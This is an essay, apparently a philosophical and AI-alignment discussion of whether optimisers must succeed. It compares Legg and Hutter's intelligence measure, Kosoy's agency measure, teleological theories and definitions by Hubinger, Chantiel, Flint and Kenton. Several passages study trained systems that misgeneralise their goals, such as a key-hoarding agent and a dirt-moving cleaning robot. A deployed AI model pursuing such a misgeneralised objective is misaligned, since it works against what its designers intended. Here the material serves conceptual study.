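The agent that hoarded useless keys had opened chests very well in training, where keys were scarce. Someone who wants to keep the success requirement could judge the agent by its performance in training. On this view, a system can fail in a particular run and still be an optimiser, as long as it would score unusually highly in the right conditions.

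It is hard to say which conditions count as expected or normal. We could average over many environments, judge the system by the information it has, or look at the conditions in which such systems normally work.

### Averaging over environments

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a player wins them both if she correctly guesses how many will land heads. Her best guess is "one", which is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. Nobody would say that she stops optimising for money whenever she guesses "one" and loses.

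The game comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π is the agent, which here means a rule giving the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
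- μ is an environment, a similar rule for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence.

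Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe can add at most about a millionth to the score.

Legg and Hutter designed their formula to measure intelligence, but someone who defines optimisers by their success could also use it. One disastrous run would then make little or no difference to an agent's score. If the disaster was bad luck, the score doesn't change, because V already averages over chance outcomes. If the environment itself makes the agent do badly, the score falls by at most that environment's weight.

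In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" If you say yes, you get the note. If you say no, he keeps it. After a few rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but in the 13th round anyone who says yes gets shot. A dim player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that what matters is taking the actions most likely to lead to success, even if these sometimes lead to failure.

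We can check this with their formula by counting each note as a reward of 1/20 and comparing the fatal game with an ordinary one:

| Player | Reward in the ordinary game | Reward in the fatal game |
|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Says no only in round 13 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The player who always says yes scores higher overall unless the fatal game has more than a seventh of the ordinary game's weight. Describing the exception in round 13 takes extra bits, and three extra bits are enough to bring the fatal game's weight below that level. In the fatal game, this player misses out on only the eight notes not yet won, because rewards can't go below zero.

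Averaging also distinguishes between the three systems that took the worst of eight policies. Suppose we repeat their choice many times, shuffling which policy leads to which outcome, and again give the outcomes utilities from 1 to 8. Suppose also that in nine cases out of ten the planner knows what the policies do, and that in the tenth it picks the worst.

| System | Utility in the original case | Average utility over shuffled cases |
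|---|---|---|
| Mistaken planner | 1 | 7.3 |
| Jammed machine | 1 | 4.5 |
| Saboteur | 1 | 1 |

The planner now looks like an optimiser, the machine does no better than chance, and the saboteur does as badly as possible, which takes skill. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that scoring very low on universal intelligence is just as hard as scoring very high, because anything that minimises rewards would maximise them if someone inverted the rewards.

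### Choosing the weights

The planner passes because we assumed that she is usually right. If we weighted the environments differently, she could fail. We can't avoid choosing weights by treating every environment equally, since there are infinitely many of them. Even with finitely many, equal weights can give every method the same average performance, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification as a basis for a definition.

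Even people who accept Occam's razor have to decide how to measure simplicity. The length of a program depends on the programming language or, strictly, on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter treat this as a minor problem because switching languages changes every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits. But the formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of program length, so a difference of ten bits changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

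Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of universal machine can overturn any verdict on an agent's performance. For example, an environment could never reward an agent that goes left first, and give full reward to every other agent. Some universal machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the rest among all other environments. On that machine, an agent that goes left first scores at most 0.001, while one that goes right first scores at least 0.999.

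This works even against AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine it uses for its own predictions. Leike and Hutter also prove the reverse, that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

They accept that these machines are unnatural, and one could reply that ordinary weights give sensible verdicts in ordinary cases. But when they wrote, nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. And in the cases that matter here, people disagree about the weights. Those who think the planner was unlucky give worlds like hers much less weight than those who think she was a fool.

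The result also depends on which environments we average over. Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very low universal intelligence because it can do nothing else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher. This ranking is reasonable for general intelligence, but Deep Blue was clearly optimising for winning at chess. For an average to show that, we would have to take it over chess games, which means deciding beforehand what Deep Blue was optimising for.

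Averaging is itself open to doubt. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, observes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that we live in only one universe, and it isn't clear why a method that does best on average over many should do especially well in ours. We also can't require success in every environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a permanently good life and the other to a permanently bad one, and nothing shows which is which. An agent that would do well if the good door were on the left would do badly if it were on the right, and learning can't help because the first choice is final.

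### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy counts the dependence on a universal machine as a major limitation of Legg and Hutter's formula. Another is that the formula assumes the agent's goal is reward, when we may want to find out what its goal is. She first proposed a measure of "goal-directed intelligence", and later revised it into what she calls the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. In the revised version, a system's score is

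A(π) = the largest value, over all U and P, of [ min K(π′) − K(U, P) ]

- π is the system's policy, a complete rule for what it would do after any history.
- U is a utility function, a candidate for the system's goal.
- P is a prior, meaning the probabilities that someone gives to the different ways the world might be before seeing any evidence. Kosoy specifies it by choosing a universal machine.
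- π′ is any policy whose expected utility, calculated with U and P, is at least as high as that of π.
- min K(π′) is the length of the shortest program for such a policy.
- K(U, P) is the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the prior together.

The first term is large when no simple policy could do as well, and the second penalises contrived interpretations. Suppose any program that plays chess as well as a certain computer needs at least 10,000 bits, and describing the goal of winning together with a suitable prior takes 1,000 bits. The computer then scores at least 9,000. If we instead interpret its goal as making exactly the moves it makes, describing the goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so the two terms roughly cancel.

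This excludes the jammed machine, which passed the test of having a simple goal. Its policy is as short as that goal, so almost nothing remains after the subtraction. The measure also depends less on the choice of reference machine than Legg and Hutter's does. Changing the reference machine shifts the score by at most a fixed number of bits, which would hardly matter for the chess computer but could matter for a thermostat.

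The formula calculates expected utility from the prior P and includes no actual outcomes, so a disaster in the real world has no direct effect on the score. A system that always fails could still score highly if it has a complicated policy that would work well in some fairly simple world.

The measure helps less with the mistaken planner if we have seen only her one choice. Describing her false belief takes extra bits, so an interpretation on which she wants the worst outcome may well score higher. Her whole policy, however, includes what she would do if she learned the truth. If she would then switch to the best policy, the interpretation that she wants the worst outcome fits her badly.

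Kosoy's formula is a proposed definition of agency. Applying it to a real system would require approximations, because nobody observes a whole policy and no program can calculate K exactly.

### Alice and the button

Kosoy's P can be read as a guess at what the system believes, which suggests judging a system by its own information. Alice, the woman whose button secretly destroys paintings, is a good case for this. A commenter invented her in the discussion of *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*.

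The commenter argues that we should judge pressing the button by what it does on average across all the worlds in which someone might receive the same proofs that it creates paintings, rather than by what it does in Alice's world. Perhaps the button creates paintings in 99 of every 100 such worlds and destroys them in the other. A policy of pressing it is then very good for paintings, even though Alice lives in one of the worlds where it destroys them.

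This gives the right answer, but the figure of 99 in 100 has to come from a prior. The commenter sees two options, both of which have drawbacks.

The first is to use the same prior for every agent. Agents with other priors will then look silly. Suppose a farmer waits two weeks to sow his seeds because he is convinced that they grow better if sown under a waxing moon. If the shared prior gives the moon no influence on seeds, waiting only shortens the growing season. He then seems to be optimising for a smaller harvest, even though he waited to get a larger one.

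The second is to use each agent's own prior, which we would first have to extract. The commenter calls this a form of "ontology identification", working out the terms in which an agent represents the world, and considers it the core problem. We can ask the farmer what he believes about the moon. With a neural network, it's less clear what to ask or where to look, and we can't simply infer its beliefs from its behaviour if we don't know its goals either.

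Using each agent's own prior also makes the test too easy to pass. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", under which departing from a certain policy very probably means never receiving reward again. An agent with this prior will stick to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. It will never discover its mistake, because the imagined environment looks the same as the ordinary one to an agent that follows the policy.

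They prove that if an agent cares about only a limited number of steps, then for any policy there is a prior that makes following it the only best choice. So we could describe the jammed machine as a perfectly rational agent that expects disaster from every other setting. It would then be doing as well as possible by the information we attributed to it.

Kosoy's penalty for complicated priors rules out many such interpretations. But we measure complexity in a common language, so the penalty also falls on an agent whose beliefs are very strange by that standard, just as a shared prior penalises the farmer. Her measure is therefore a compromise between the commenter's two options. It allows agents to have different beliefs but counts the stranger ones against them.

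Even with genuine beliefs and perfect reasoning, an agent can do worse than chance. Leike and Hutter consider a task in which an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior follows a policy that gets only one digit in three right, while guessing by coin toss would get half right.

### The best plan by the system's own evaluation

A weaker condition requires only that the system choose the plan that scores highest by its own evaluation, whether or not its beliefs are reasonable.

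The mistaken planner meets this condition for the best outcome, because she ranked the eight policies and chose the one she ranked highest. The saboteur meets it for the worst outcome. The jammed machine doesn't evaluate the options, so it can't meet the condition for any outcome. We can tell the three apart from a single choice if we can see whether and how each one evaluated the options.

A search can fail even this condition. The salesman who always travelled to the cheapest unvisited city was plainly trying to save money, and he knew every fare. Yet his round trip was the most expensive available, as he would have found by adding up the fares.

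His problem was small enough to solve by checking every route, but larger ones may not be. Kosoy notes that when some actions are irreversible, even approximating the policy with the highest expected utility is NP-hard, including when the agent is considering only a few hypotheses about its environment. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that is both reliable and fast on large cases, and most computer scientists think there is none. If an optimiser had to choose the best plan by its own evaluation, few real systems facing such problems would qualify.

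We could require only that the system choose the best of the plans it examined. Gradient descent with too long a step seems to fail this condition too, since it ends somewhere worse than its starting point. But it measures only the slope at each point, not the height, so perhaps it makes no evaluation of the points that its choice could contradict. A system that examines just one plan would meet the condition automatically, so we would also have to require that it examine at least two.

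People also act against their own evaluations. A smoker may conclude that it would be best not to have another cigarette, and then light one. She doesn't seem to be optimising for her health at that moment. The salesman also ended up with a plan that was bad by his own standard, but he was optimising for a low price. The fares guided each of his choices, whereas the smoker's view of her health didn't guide hers. A condition about which plan ranks highest doesn't capture this difference.

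A defender could say that the method only has to produce good plans under normal conditions. The salesman's method usually does when prices follow distances on a map, and gradient descent usually does with a sensible step size. But the defender then has to explain what makes conditions normal.

### What such behaviour normally achieves

In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), the philosopher Larry Wright analyses what it means to do something for the sake of a goal. On his account, a system does B for the sake of G if two things are true:

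- B tends to bring about G.
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A dog may scratch at a door because scratching tends to make someone open it. Scratching can tend to work and still fail occasionally, so if the family is out one evening and the scratching achieves nothing, the dog is still scratching to get outside.

The second condition excludes Filan's liver. What the liver does tends to raise his bank balance, but the liver doesn't do it because of that tendency. The bottle cap is harder to exclude. People put caps on bottles because caps keep the water in, so keeping the water in is the cap's function, in a related sense that Wright also analyses. A definition of optimisers would need a further condition to distinguish things that optimise from things that have a function.

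In "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959), Israel Scheffler raised a problem for earlier theories of this sort. Some scientists had explained purposeful behaviour as behaviour guided by signals from the goal, as the heat of a target might guide a missile. But a cat may wait at an empty mousehole, where there is no mouse to send it signals. Philosophers call this the problem of the missing goal-object.

Wright's analysis also faces this problem if we consider only this hole, since waiting there has no tendency to catch anything. He can reply that waiting at mouseholes does in general tend to catch mice, and that this is why cats do it.

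This reply works well for the cat, but it makes the answer depend on how we describe the behaviour. In 1988, some doctors prescribed encainide to heart patients. Giving encainide to such patients tended to kill them, and suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs wasn't much better, but treating patients according to the medical knowledge of the day did, on the whole, tend to save lives. A doctor who prescribed encainide was doing all three, so she was prescribing for the sake of her patients' survival under the last description but not under the first.

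So the verdict depends on which description we choose, much as it depended on the choice of weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. The natural choice is the description under which the doctor was acting, but we find that description by asking what she was trying to do.

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) makes the choice on the basis of history. Roughly, the function of a biological trait is whatever earlier copies of it did that helps explain why copies exist now. The function of hearts is to pump blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood left descendants with hearts.

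On this account, a thing can have a function that it almost never performs. A man releases millions of sperm at a time, and nearly all of them die without reaching an egg. Fertilising an egg is still a sperm's function, because every man alive descends from men whose sperm did it. The normal conditions for performing a function are those in which earlier copies of the thing performed it, however rare those conditions are.

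A sperm would do very badly on any average over the situations that sperm face. Millikan's account still requires success, but the success of a few ancestors is enough. It can also explain the cat waiting at an empty mousehole, since earlier cats that waited at mouseholes caught enough mice to raise kittens.

### First attempts and lasting mistakes

Millikan's account has most trouble with things that have no history, because a function in her sense requires one. Yet a system can evaluate plans on the first day of its existence, and Legg and Hutter's formula applies to agents of any origin.

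On Millikan's account, a new action can get its function from the older mechanism that produced it. If a chameleon sits on an unusual surface and turns a colour that no chameleon has ever been, the colour still has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism that changes its colour has that function. In the same way, a new plan can get a function from the human ability to plan.

The harder case is something with no relevant past, such as a working chess program that a random number generator happens to print. By Millikan's account, none of the program's parts has a function, because no one designed it and it has no predecessors, whereas an identical program that somebody wrote on purpose has many parts with functions. Yet both programs compare the same moves and beat the same opponents. Treating them differently may be acceptable in a theory of functions, and Millikan does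 accept consequences of this kind. But it's a serious drawback in a definition of optimisers, especially for programmers like Filan's, who need to know what a piece of code will do.

Wright's analysis applies to first attempts that succeed. An engineer designs a completely new kind of bridge because she calculates that it will carry traffic. If she is right, the design tends to carry traffic and she chose it for that reason. If her calculations are wrong and the bridge falls down, the design never had that tendency, so Wright would have to appeal to a broader kind of behaviour, such as designing bridges by calculation.

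Systems that are always wrong pose a wider problem for this view. The planner who thinks that 8 is the best rank, when it is the worst, gets the worst outcome every time. Averaging helps her only if we include worlds in which 8 really is the best rank. Even if these make up half of the total, her average utility is 4.5, the same as the jammed machine's.

For Millikan, it could matter how the planner came to make her mistake. If she used to work in an office where 8 meant the best, choosing the policy ranked 8 succeeded there, and one could call those conditions normal. If she instead misread the instructions on her first day, choosing that policy has never succeeded, and one would have to appeal to a more general ability, such as understanding instructions, which usually serves people well.

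For many centuries, European doctors bled patients with fevers, which probably harmed far more of them than it helped. Bleeding didn't tend to cure fevers, so it fails Wright's first condition. It also spread because doctors believed it worked, not because it did, so it doesn't have a history of success as sperm do.

Almost anyone who tries to do something would pass the test if we again appealed to a more general ability, such as the doctors' ability to learn from their teachers, which did help people in other ways. Nearly every human mistake comes from some ability that is useful elsewhere.

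The condition about a system's own evaluation handles these doctors most simply. A doctor who compared the treatments he knew and chose bleeding because he rated it highest meets the condition with respect to curing his patient. But he could meet it throughout his career without curing anyone, so the condition hardly requires success.

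## The view that success is not required

Someone who thinks optimising doesn't require success can say that a doctor who bled his patients was optimising for their recovery. On this view, optimising is a way of working, regardless of how well it turns out.

Suppose two friends are driving to the same wedding with the same navigation program, but one has an outdated map. It still shows a bridge that a flood destroyed last month, so the program directs her to a riverbank. If optimising requires success, the program is optimising her friend's journey but not hers, even though it runs the same code and compares routes in the same way for both. To fix the problem, an engineer would update the map and leave the code alone.

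The program's search also explains what went wrong. The program found the fastest route on the old map, which crossed the bridge. A worse program might have missed that route and sent her by a slower road that was still open. Anyone who denies that the program was optimising her journey loses the best explanation of why she ended up at the river.

But "a way of working" is vague, and a definition has to specify which way. People have proposed several answers, and most of them still require some form of success.

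### Searching by an objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for whatever scores highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The search space might contain plans, strategies or, for a program that trains neural networks, possible settings of a network's internal numbers. The definition requires candidates, an objective, and a process that compares the candidates by that objective, but it doesn't require the chosen candidate to work.

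The mistaken planner and the saboteur both meet this definition because each compares eight policies by an objective. The jammed machine doesn't meet it because it compares nothing. A bottle cap doesn't meet it either, though its designer did search through possible ways of keeping water in a bottle.

In one of their examples, training has produced a cleaning robot that wants to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that it destroys dirt by picking it up. The robot achieves nothing by its own standard, because the dirt has only moved, but it keeps the floors clean, which is why training selected it. If it learns that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning. Anyone who judged the robot by its results would call it an optimiser for clean floors and would expect it to keep cleaning.

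In an interview on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts, Hubinger explains why he prefers to define optimisers by their internal structure. Two trained models, one that searches according to an objective and one that follows rules of thumb, may behave identically throughout training but very differently in a new situation. He also wants to ask how likely training is to produce an optimiser. The answer depends partly on which internal structures the training method tends to produce, so it helps to know what an optimiser looks like inside.

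This definition can include systems that fail, such as the navigation program that sent a wedding guest to a riverbank, and exclude systems that succeed. OpenAI Five was a set of programs that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. Hubinger guesses that they relied on many rules of thumb and did little searching. If he is right, they weren't optimisers under this definition, even when they won.

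Some people think this makes the definition too narrow. The agent that hoarded useless keys may not have searched either, since even a small network can learn to head for the nearest key without comparing plans. It still pursued keys as persistently as a system that searched for ways to get them. The difference may not matter much to someone worried about trained systems pursuing the wrong thing.

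Critics have also objected that people wouldn't qualify, because presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes a function for us to maximise. Filan says in the interview that he is often on autopilot: he jumps at loud noises, follows his calendar, and cooks when he is hungry. Hubinger replies that it would be impractical for anyone to compare every possible option before moving. People may act on habits most of the time and use planning to revise them. He thinks people clearly search and plan at least sometimes, though he considers them an untypical example of what he has in mind.

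His reply deals with the search but not with the explicit objective. Someone choosing between two flats may have no formula for weighing a shorter commute against a balcony, and may not know how much she cares about balconies until she stands on one. She is still comparing the flats by how good they would be to live in. We could relax the definition so that the objective only has to guide the comparison and need not be explicitly represented in her mind. This would fit people better, but it would make the objective harder to identify. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that definitions based on a system's internal workings have trouble drawing boundaries, just as definitions based on behaviour do.

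### A maximiser that minimises

Filan asks Hubinger what objective a badly written program for getting through a maze has. The program contains a function called "my_utility", which measures the length of a path, and another called "my_maximizer", which is supposed to find the path with the highest utility. The programmer has made a mistake, so "my_maximizer" finds the one with the lowest utility, and the program returns the shortest path.

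Hubinger answers that the program's objective is the opposite of what the names suggest, so the program is searching for short paths. This seems right, because nothing in the program treats a short path as a mistake, and the names don't affect what it does. If the programmer wanted long paths, he is the one who failed.

But Hubinger's answer still requires a kind of success. The program counts as searching for short paths because its search selects short paths. So although a search can fail in the outside world, it can't consistently select the candidates it scores lowest, because then we would say it had the opposite objective. The mistaken planner meets this condition, since her mistake is about the outside world.

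Searches that sometimes select badly even by their own standard are a less clear case. Filan says that the optimisers he writes often fail to find the maximum. He asks whether there is an alternative to either trusting the variable names or treating whatever the program produced as its objective. Hubinger replies that he is talking only about models with a fairly coherent search and objective, and that many models have neither.

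The travelling salesman is an intermediate case. Nobody would conclude from his expensive round trip that he wanted to spend as much as possible, because his method does acceptably on ordinary maps. We can tell whether he is searching for low or high costs from how his method performs across a range of cases.

### Being easy to redirect

People can use the same optimisation algorithm for many different purposes, and Chantiel's definition is based on this fact. In the version with the success requirement, an optimiser has to meet two conditions:

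- It scores unusually highly on some objective function.
- For a very wide variety of other objective functions, there is a fairly short and concrete description of a change that would make it score unusually highly on those instead.

A description is short enough if it is much shorter than a from-scratch description of a suitable system. It also has to be concrete. Otherwise a toaster would qualify, because we could just describe "a toaster, except that it's superb at making paperclips".

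According to Chantiel, people qualify as optimisers because we can describe a change in someone's psychology that would make him obsessed with cardboard boxes. Evolution qualifies because we can change which creatures reproduce. Toasters don't, because a mechanism for browning bread is of little use for anything else.

Chantiel then dropped the condition that the system itself scores highly, to include people whose plans backfire. The man who started a war to improve the world now qualifies as an optimiser. Although he was badly wrong about war, he knows where to find cardboard, so if a change in his psychology made him care only about cardboard boxes, he would probably get hold of a great many.

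This also shows that the revised definition still requires success. The altered versions of the man must do unusually well, even though he doesn't have to achieve anything himself. They can do this only if most of his beliefs are true.

The navigation program illustrates how much has to be true. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe the code that finds routes, a million to describe an accurate map, and 50 to describe an objective, such as reaching a certain address or avoiding tolls. Correcting the map's entry for one bridge also takes 50. The table shows how many bits of description we need to get a program that works well for a new objective, depending on what we start with.

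| Starting point | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Program with an accurate map | 50 |
| Program with one missing bridge on its map | 100 |
| Program with a map of the wrong city | 1,000,050 |
| Nothing | 1,010,050 |

The program with one mistake on its map easily qualifies. So does the planner who thinks 8 is the best rank, because one short sentence would correct her. The program with a map of the wrong city searches exactly as well as the other programs, but starting from it shortens the description by less than 1%, which hardly counts as "much shorter". Similarly, a person with a false general picture of the world might compare her options very carefully and still not count as an optimiser.

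A defender of this view could say that we shouldn't count the bits needed to correct a system's picture of the world, so the program with the wrong map would qualify as an optimiser. But the test would then be how well a system would do if it were properly informed, which still requires success under suitable conditions.

Chantiel ends by informally defining an optimiser as something that "can perform well on some objective function, for a reason that generalizes". This still requires good performance, if only potentially. One suggested test is to explain how the system works to an agent that isn't clever enough to have invented it. If the agent can then build things that do well at other objectives, the system is an optimiser. The program with the wrong map would pass, because the agent could learn from its code how to find routes. A textbook on gradient descent might also pass, although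 it isn't optimising anything.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader, is that a chess program full of chess-specific rules is hard to convert to draughts or Go. The reader suggested that Chantiel had defined a general optimiser. Chantiel replied that if the program plans its moves, one could keep the planning part and replace the rest. Chantiel also worried about systems whose objective is so tangled up with their workings that changing it would break them, and proposed an extra clause to include these, but admitted it was rather ad hoc.

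A bigger problem is that the revised definition doesn't specify what an optimiser is optimising for. Chantiel dropped the only condition that referred to the system's own objective, and what remains refers only to other objectives. So the man who started the war counts as an optimiser, but the definition doesn't settle whether he was optimising for a better world. We could look for the part of him that would have to change to redirect him, but that means finding his objective by some other method.

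### Flint's version

Flint calls a similar property "retargetability". In *The ground of optimization*, a system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target but leave it an optimising system. A robot moving a vase to one place will move it to another if someone alters a few locations in its memory. No such change will make a ball in a valley roll somewhere else. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require altering the genes in all its cells at once.

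For Flint, retargetability is one of the ways in which optimising systems differ, and a system can be an optimising system without it. A retargetable system has to succeed twice, because it must reach its original target before it is changed and a new target afterwards.

This leads to an odd result for the gardener who kills her lawn with fertiliser. Suppose a small change in her brain makes her want a brown lawn instead of a green one. She still thinks fertiliser makes grass green, so she stops using it, and the lawn recovers. Because her mistake is consistent, she and her lawn are retargetable in Flint's sense, but the target is always the opposite of what she wants.

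Flint also describes a robot that pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley, but would push it to the highest point if someone reversed a sign in its code. A change like this could turn a well-informed planner into a saboteur, but it wouldn't produce the mistaken planner, who has the same objective as the well-informed one. We have to change what the mistaken planner knows to distinguish her from a saboteur.

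### Adapting to different consequences

Kenton and colleagues define agents by how they respond to changes in what their actions do. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will stop the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does count as one, because it would choose different prices if it knew that its customers responded to them differently.

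In the simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%.

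Suppose someone now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. Either change makes left the better choice, with a 70% chance of cheese. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will switch to left. It will still miss the cheese 30% of the time, but the definition doesn't require it to succeed.

The same approach can distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. Suppose where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

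We can run experiments like these on the three systems that took the worst of eight policies. We'll call that policy A and the policy that leads to the best outcome H. In one experiment, we tell each system what all the policies really do. In another, we swap the results of A and H, so that A leads to the best outcome and H to the worst, and tell each system what every policy now does.

| System | Original choice | After learning the truth | After the exchange, if told |
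|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken planner | A | H | A |
| Saboteur | A | A | H |
| Jammed machine | A | A | A |

The planner is the only system that switches policies when she learns the truth. After the exchange, only the saboteur switches, because H is now the most damaging policy. The planner stays with A, which now does what she always thought it did. Both experiments are needed to identify all three systems, but neither depends on how well any of them did originally.

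The systems have to know about the changes. If someone secretly swapped the results, the saboteur would keep taking A and bring about the best outcome by accident. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a mouse could learn about a change through repeated trials, while we can usually just tell a person.

Telling people that their methods are failing doesn't always work as a test, though. A doctor who bled his patients might have read that bleeding was killing them, dismissed the report, and carried on, just as the saboteur would. To classify him correctly, we have to ask what he would have done if he had believed the report. So the test isn't purely about behaviour, at least for stubborn people.

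### Systems that cannot learn

The definition also excludes some systems that people often describe as having goals. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this.

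They treat trained networks the same way. Training would have produced different behaviour in a different environment, but a network that has stopped learning generally won't adjust when its actions start having different effects. On this account, the network that ran past the coin was not an agent by itself, though it was one together with its training. Some networks can adjust without further training if their input describes the change. GPT-4, for example, changed its advice when a user mentioned that an ambulance was coming.

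A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper objects that most people think of an agent as a physical thing, and would find it strange to include the process that made it. Another difficulty is that if a definition included this process, whether something is an optimiser would depend on its history, as a thing's function does on Millikan's account. If a mason had cut the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the mason together would count as an agent, because he would have cut a larger rock for a wider pipe, but an identical rock that had fallen into the pipe would not.

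Kenton and colleagues' informal definition of an agent requires only that a system adapts, but their proof that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals assumes success. It assumes that every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, including after each experimental change. Someone who learned that her plan was failing and switched to an equally bad one would satisfy the informal definition but violate this assumption.

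*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) allows agents to fall short of the best decision by a limited amount. In one example, a doctor treats patients whose diseases we can't observe. By changing how common the diseases are and watching how the doctor's treatments change, we can work out what causes what. In experiments with simulated agents, the method identified the causes with high accuracy even when the agents could make fairly large errors. Allowing for errors is more realistic than assuming perfect agents, but the agents still have to do reasonably well after each change.

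The two experiments on the eight policies remain just as useful for explaining how the three systems differ. In a discussion of the paper under a post by zac_kenton, co-author Tom Everitt says he values this kind of work mainly because it clarifies concepts. He considers it almost irrelevant whether it also leads to practical algorithms.

### Belief and desire

The planner changes her policy when she learns the truth because her choice depends on her beliefs as well as her desires. Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) bases its account of goal-directed behaviour on belief and desire. Roughly, someone does B in order to achieve G if she does B because she wants G and believes that B will contribute to G.

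Wright's analysis requires that B actually tends to bring about G. Woodfield's requires only that the agent believes it does, so it covers the doctors who bled their patients and the engineer whose new kind of bridge falls down. If cats have beliefs, it also covers a cat at an empty mousehole, because the cat can believe there is a mouse inside.

The word "because" matters, since a man may want to be healthy and believe that running is good for him, but go running only because he hopes to meet a neighbour. He isn't running in order to be healthy. He might carry on if he learned that running was bad for his knees, but he would probably stop if the neighbour moved away.

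This account also distinguishes the three systems, because the planner and the saboteur have different desires and beliefs, and the machine has neither. The account explains why the man who started the war was trying to improve the world, however the war turned out.

The account has more trouble with simple systems. Woodfield wanted a unified account of the language of goals and functions, which people use for animals and machines as well as for one another. Tugby, in a more recent book also called *Teleology*, suggests that snake plants and thermostats are arguably goal-directed systems too, but it is hard to believe that a snake plant wants anything.

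*Folk-Psychological Explanations* explains a thermostat's behaviour in terms of belief and desire, with quotation marks around the mental words. The thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it warmer, and closes the switch. This explanation works well enough when the thermostat controls a heater. If it controls an air conditioner instead, we would have to say that it falsely "thinks" that closing the switch warms the room. But no evidence could change this supposed belief, which only reflects what the designers assumed when they built the thermostat.

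Some philosophers would start from the behaviour of such systems and explain minds later. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes a common view on which goal-directed systems are those that tend to seek or maintain a goal. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is such a system, but a pendulum coming to rest isn't, and the view's defenders have to explain the difference. In *Rational Animals*, Okrent argues that goal-directedness is more basic than the contents of mental states. If he is right, Woodfield is wrong to explain goal-directedness in terms of those contents.

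Woodfield's account could still be correct for people and other systems with beliefs, while plants and thermostats have goals only in a looser sense. That would be a reasonable concession, since the account handles the mistaken planner correctly. But we would need some limit on which systems can have false beliefs. Without one, someone could claim that a stone wants to fly and mistakenly believes that lying still will make it fly.

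## Whether an objective can be identified without assuming success

If optimising doesn't require success, someone could claim that a stone lying on the ground is optimising for flight but is very bad at it. They could just as well claim that it is optimising for paperclips. The stone's behaviour can't rule out either objective, because a sufficiently bad optimiser for either one would also just lie on the ground.

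The main argument for keeping the success requirement is that it lets us rule out objectives. If an optimiser has to score unusually highly on its objective, we can rule out making paperclips as a system's objective by counting the paperclips it makes. Without the requirement, we can apparently give any system any objective, as long as we also call the system incompetent enough. *Defining optimization* mentions the opposite problem, which is that if we invent an objective to fit the behaviour, every system succeeds perfectly at doing whatever it happens to do.

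### Any behaviour fits any aim

The problem goes well beyond stones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who watches a person and tries to work out what she wants. They describe the person by two things:

- Her reward function, R, gives a score to each action in each situation.
- Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, π, that covers every situation.

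The planner p contains all her skill, biases and false beliefs. Together, p and her reward function R produce her behaviour π, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming he already knows all of π. He can predict everything she will do, so he would learn nothing by watching her for longer. He only has to split π into p and R.

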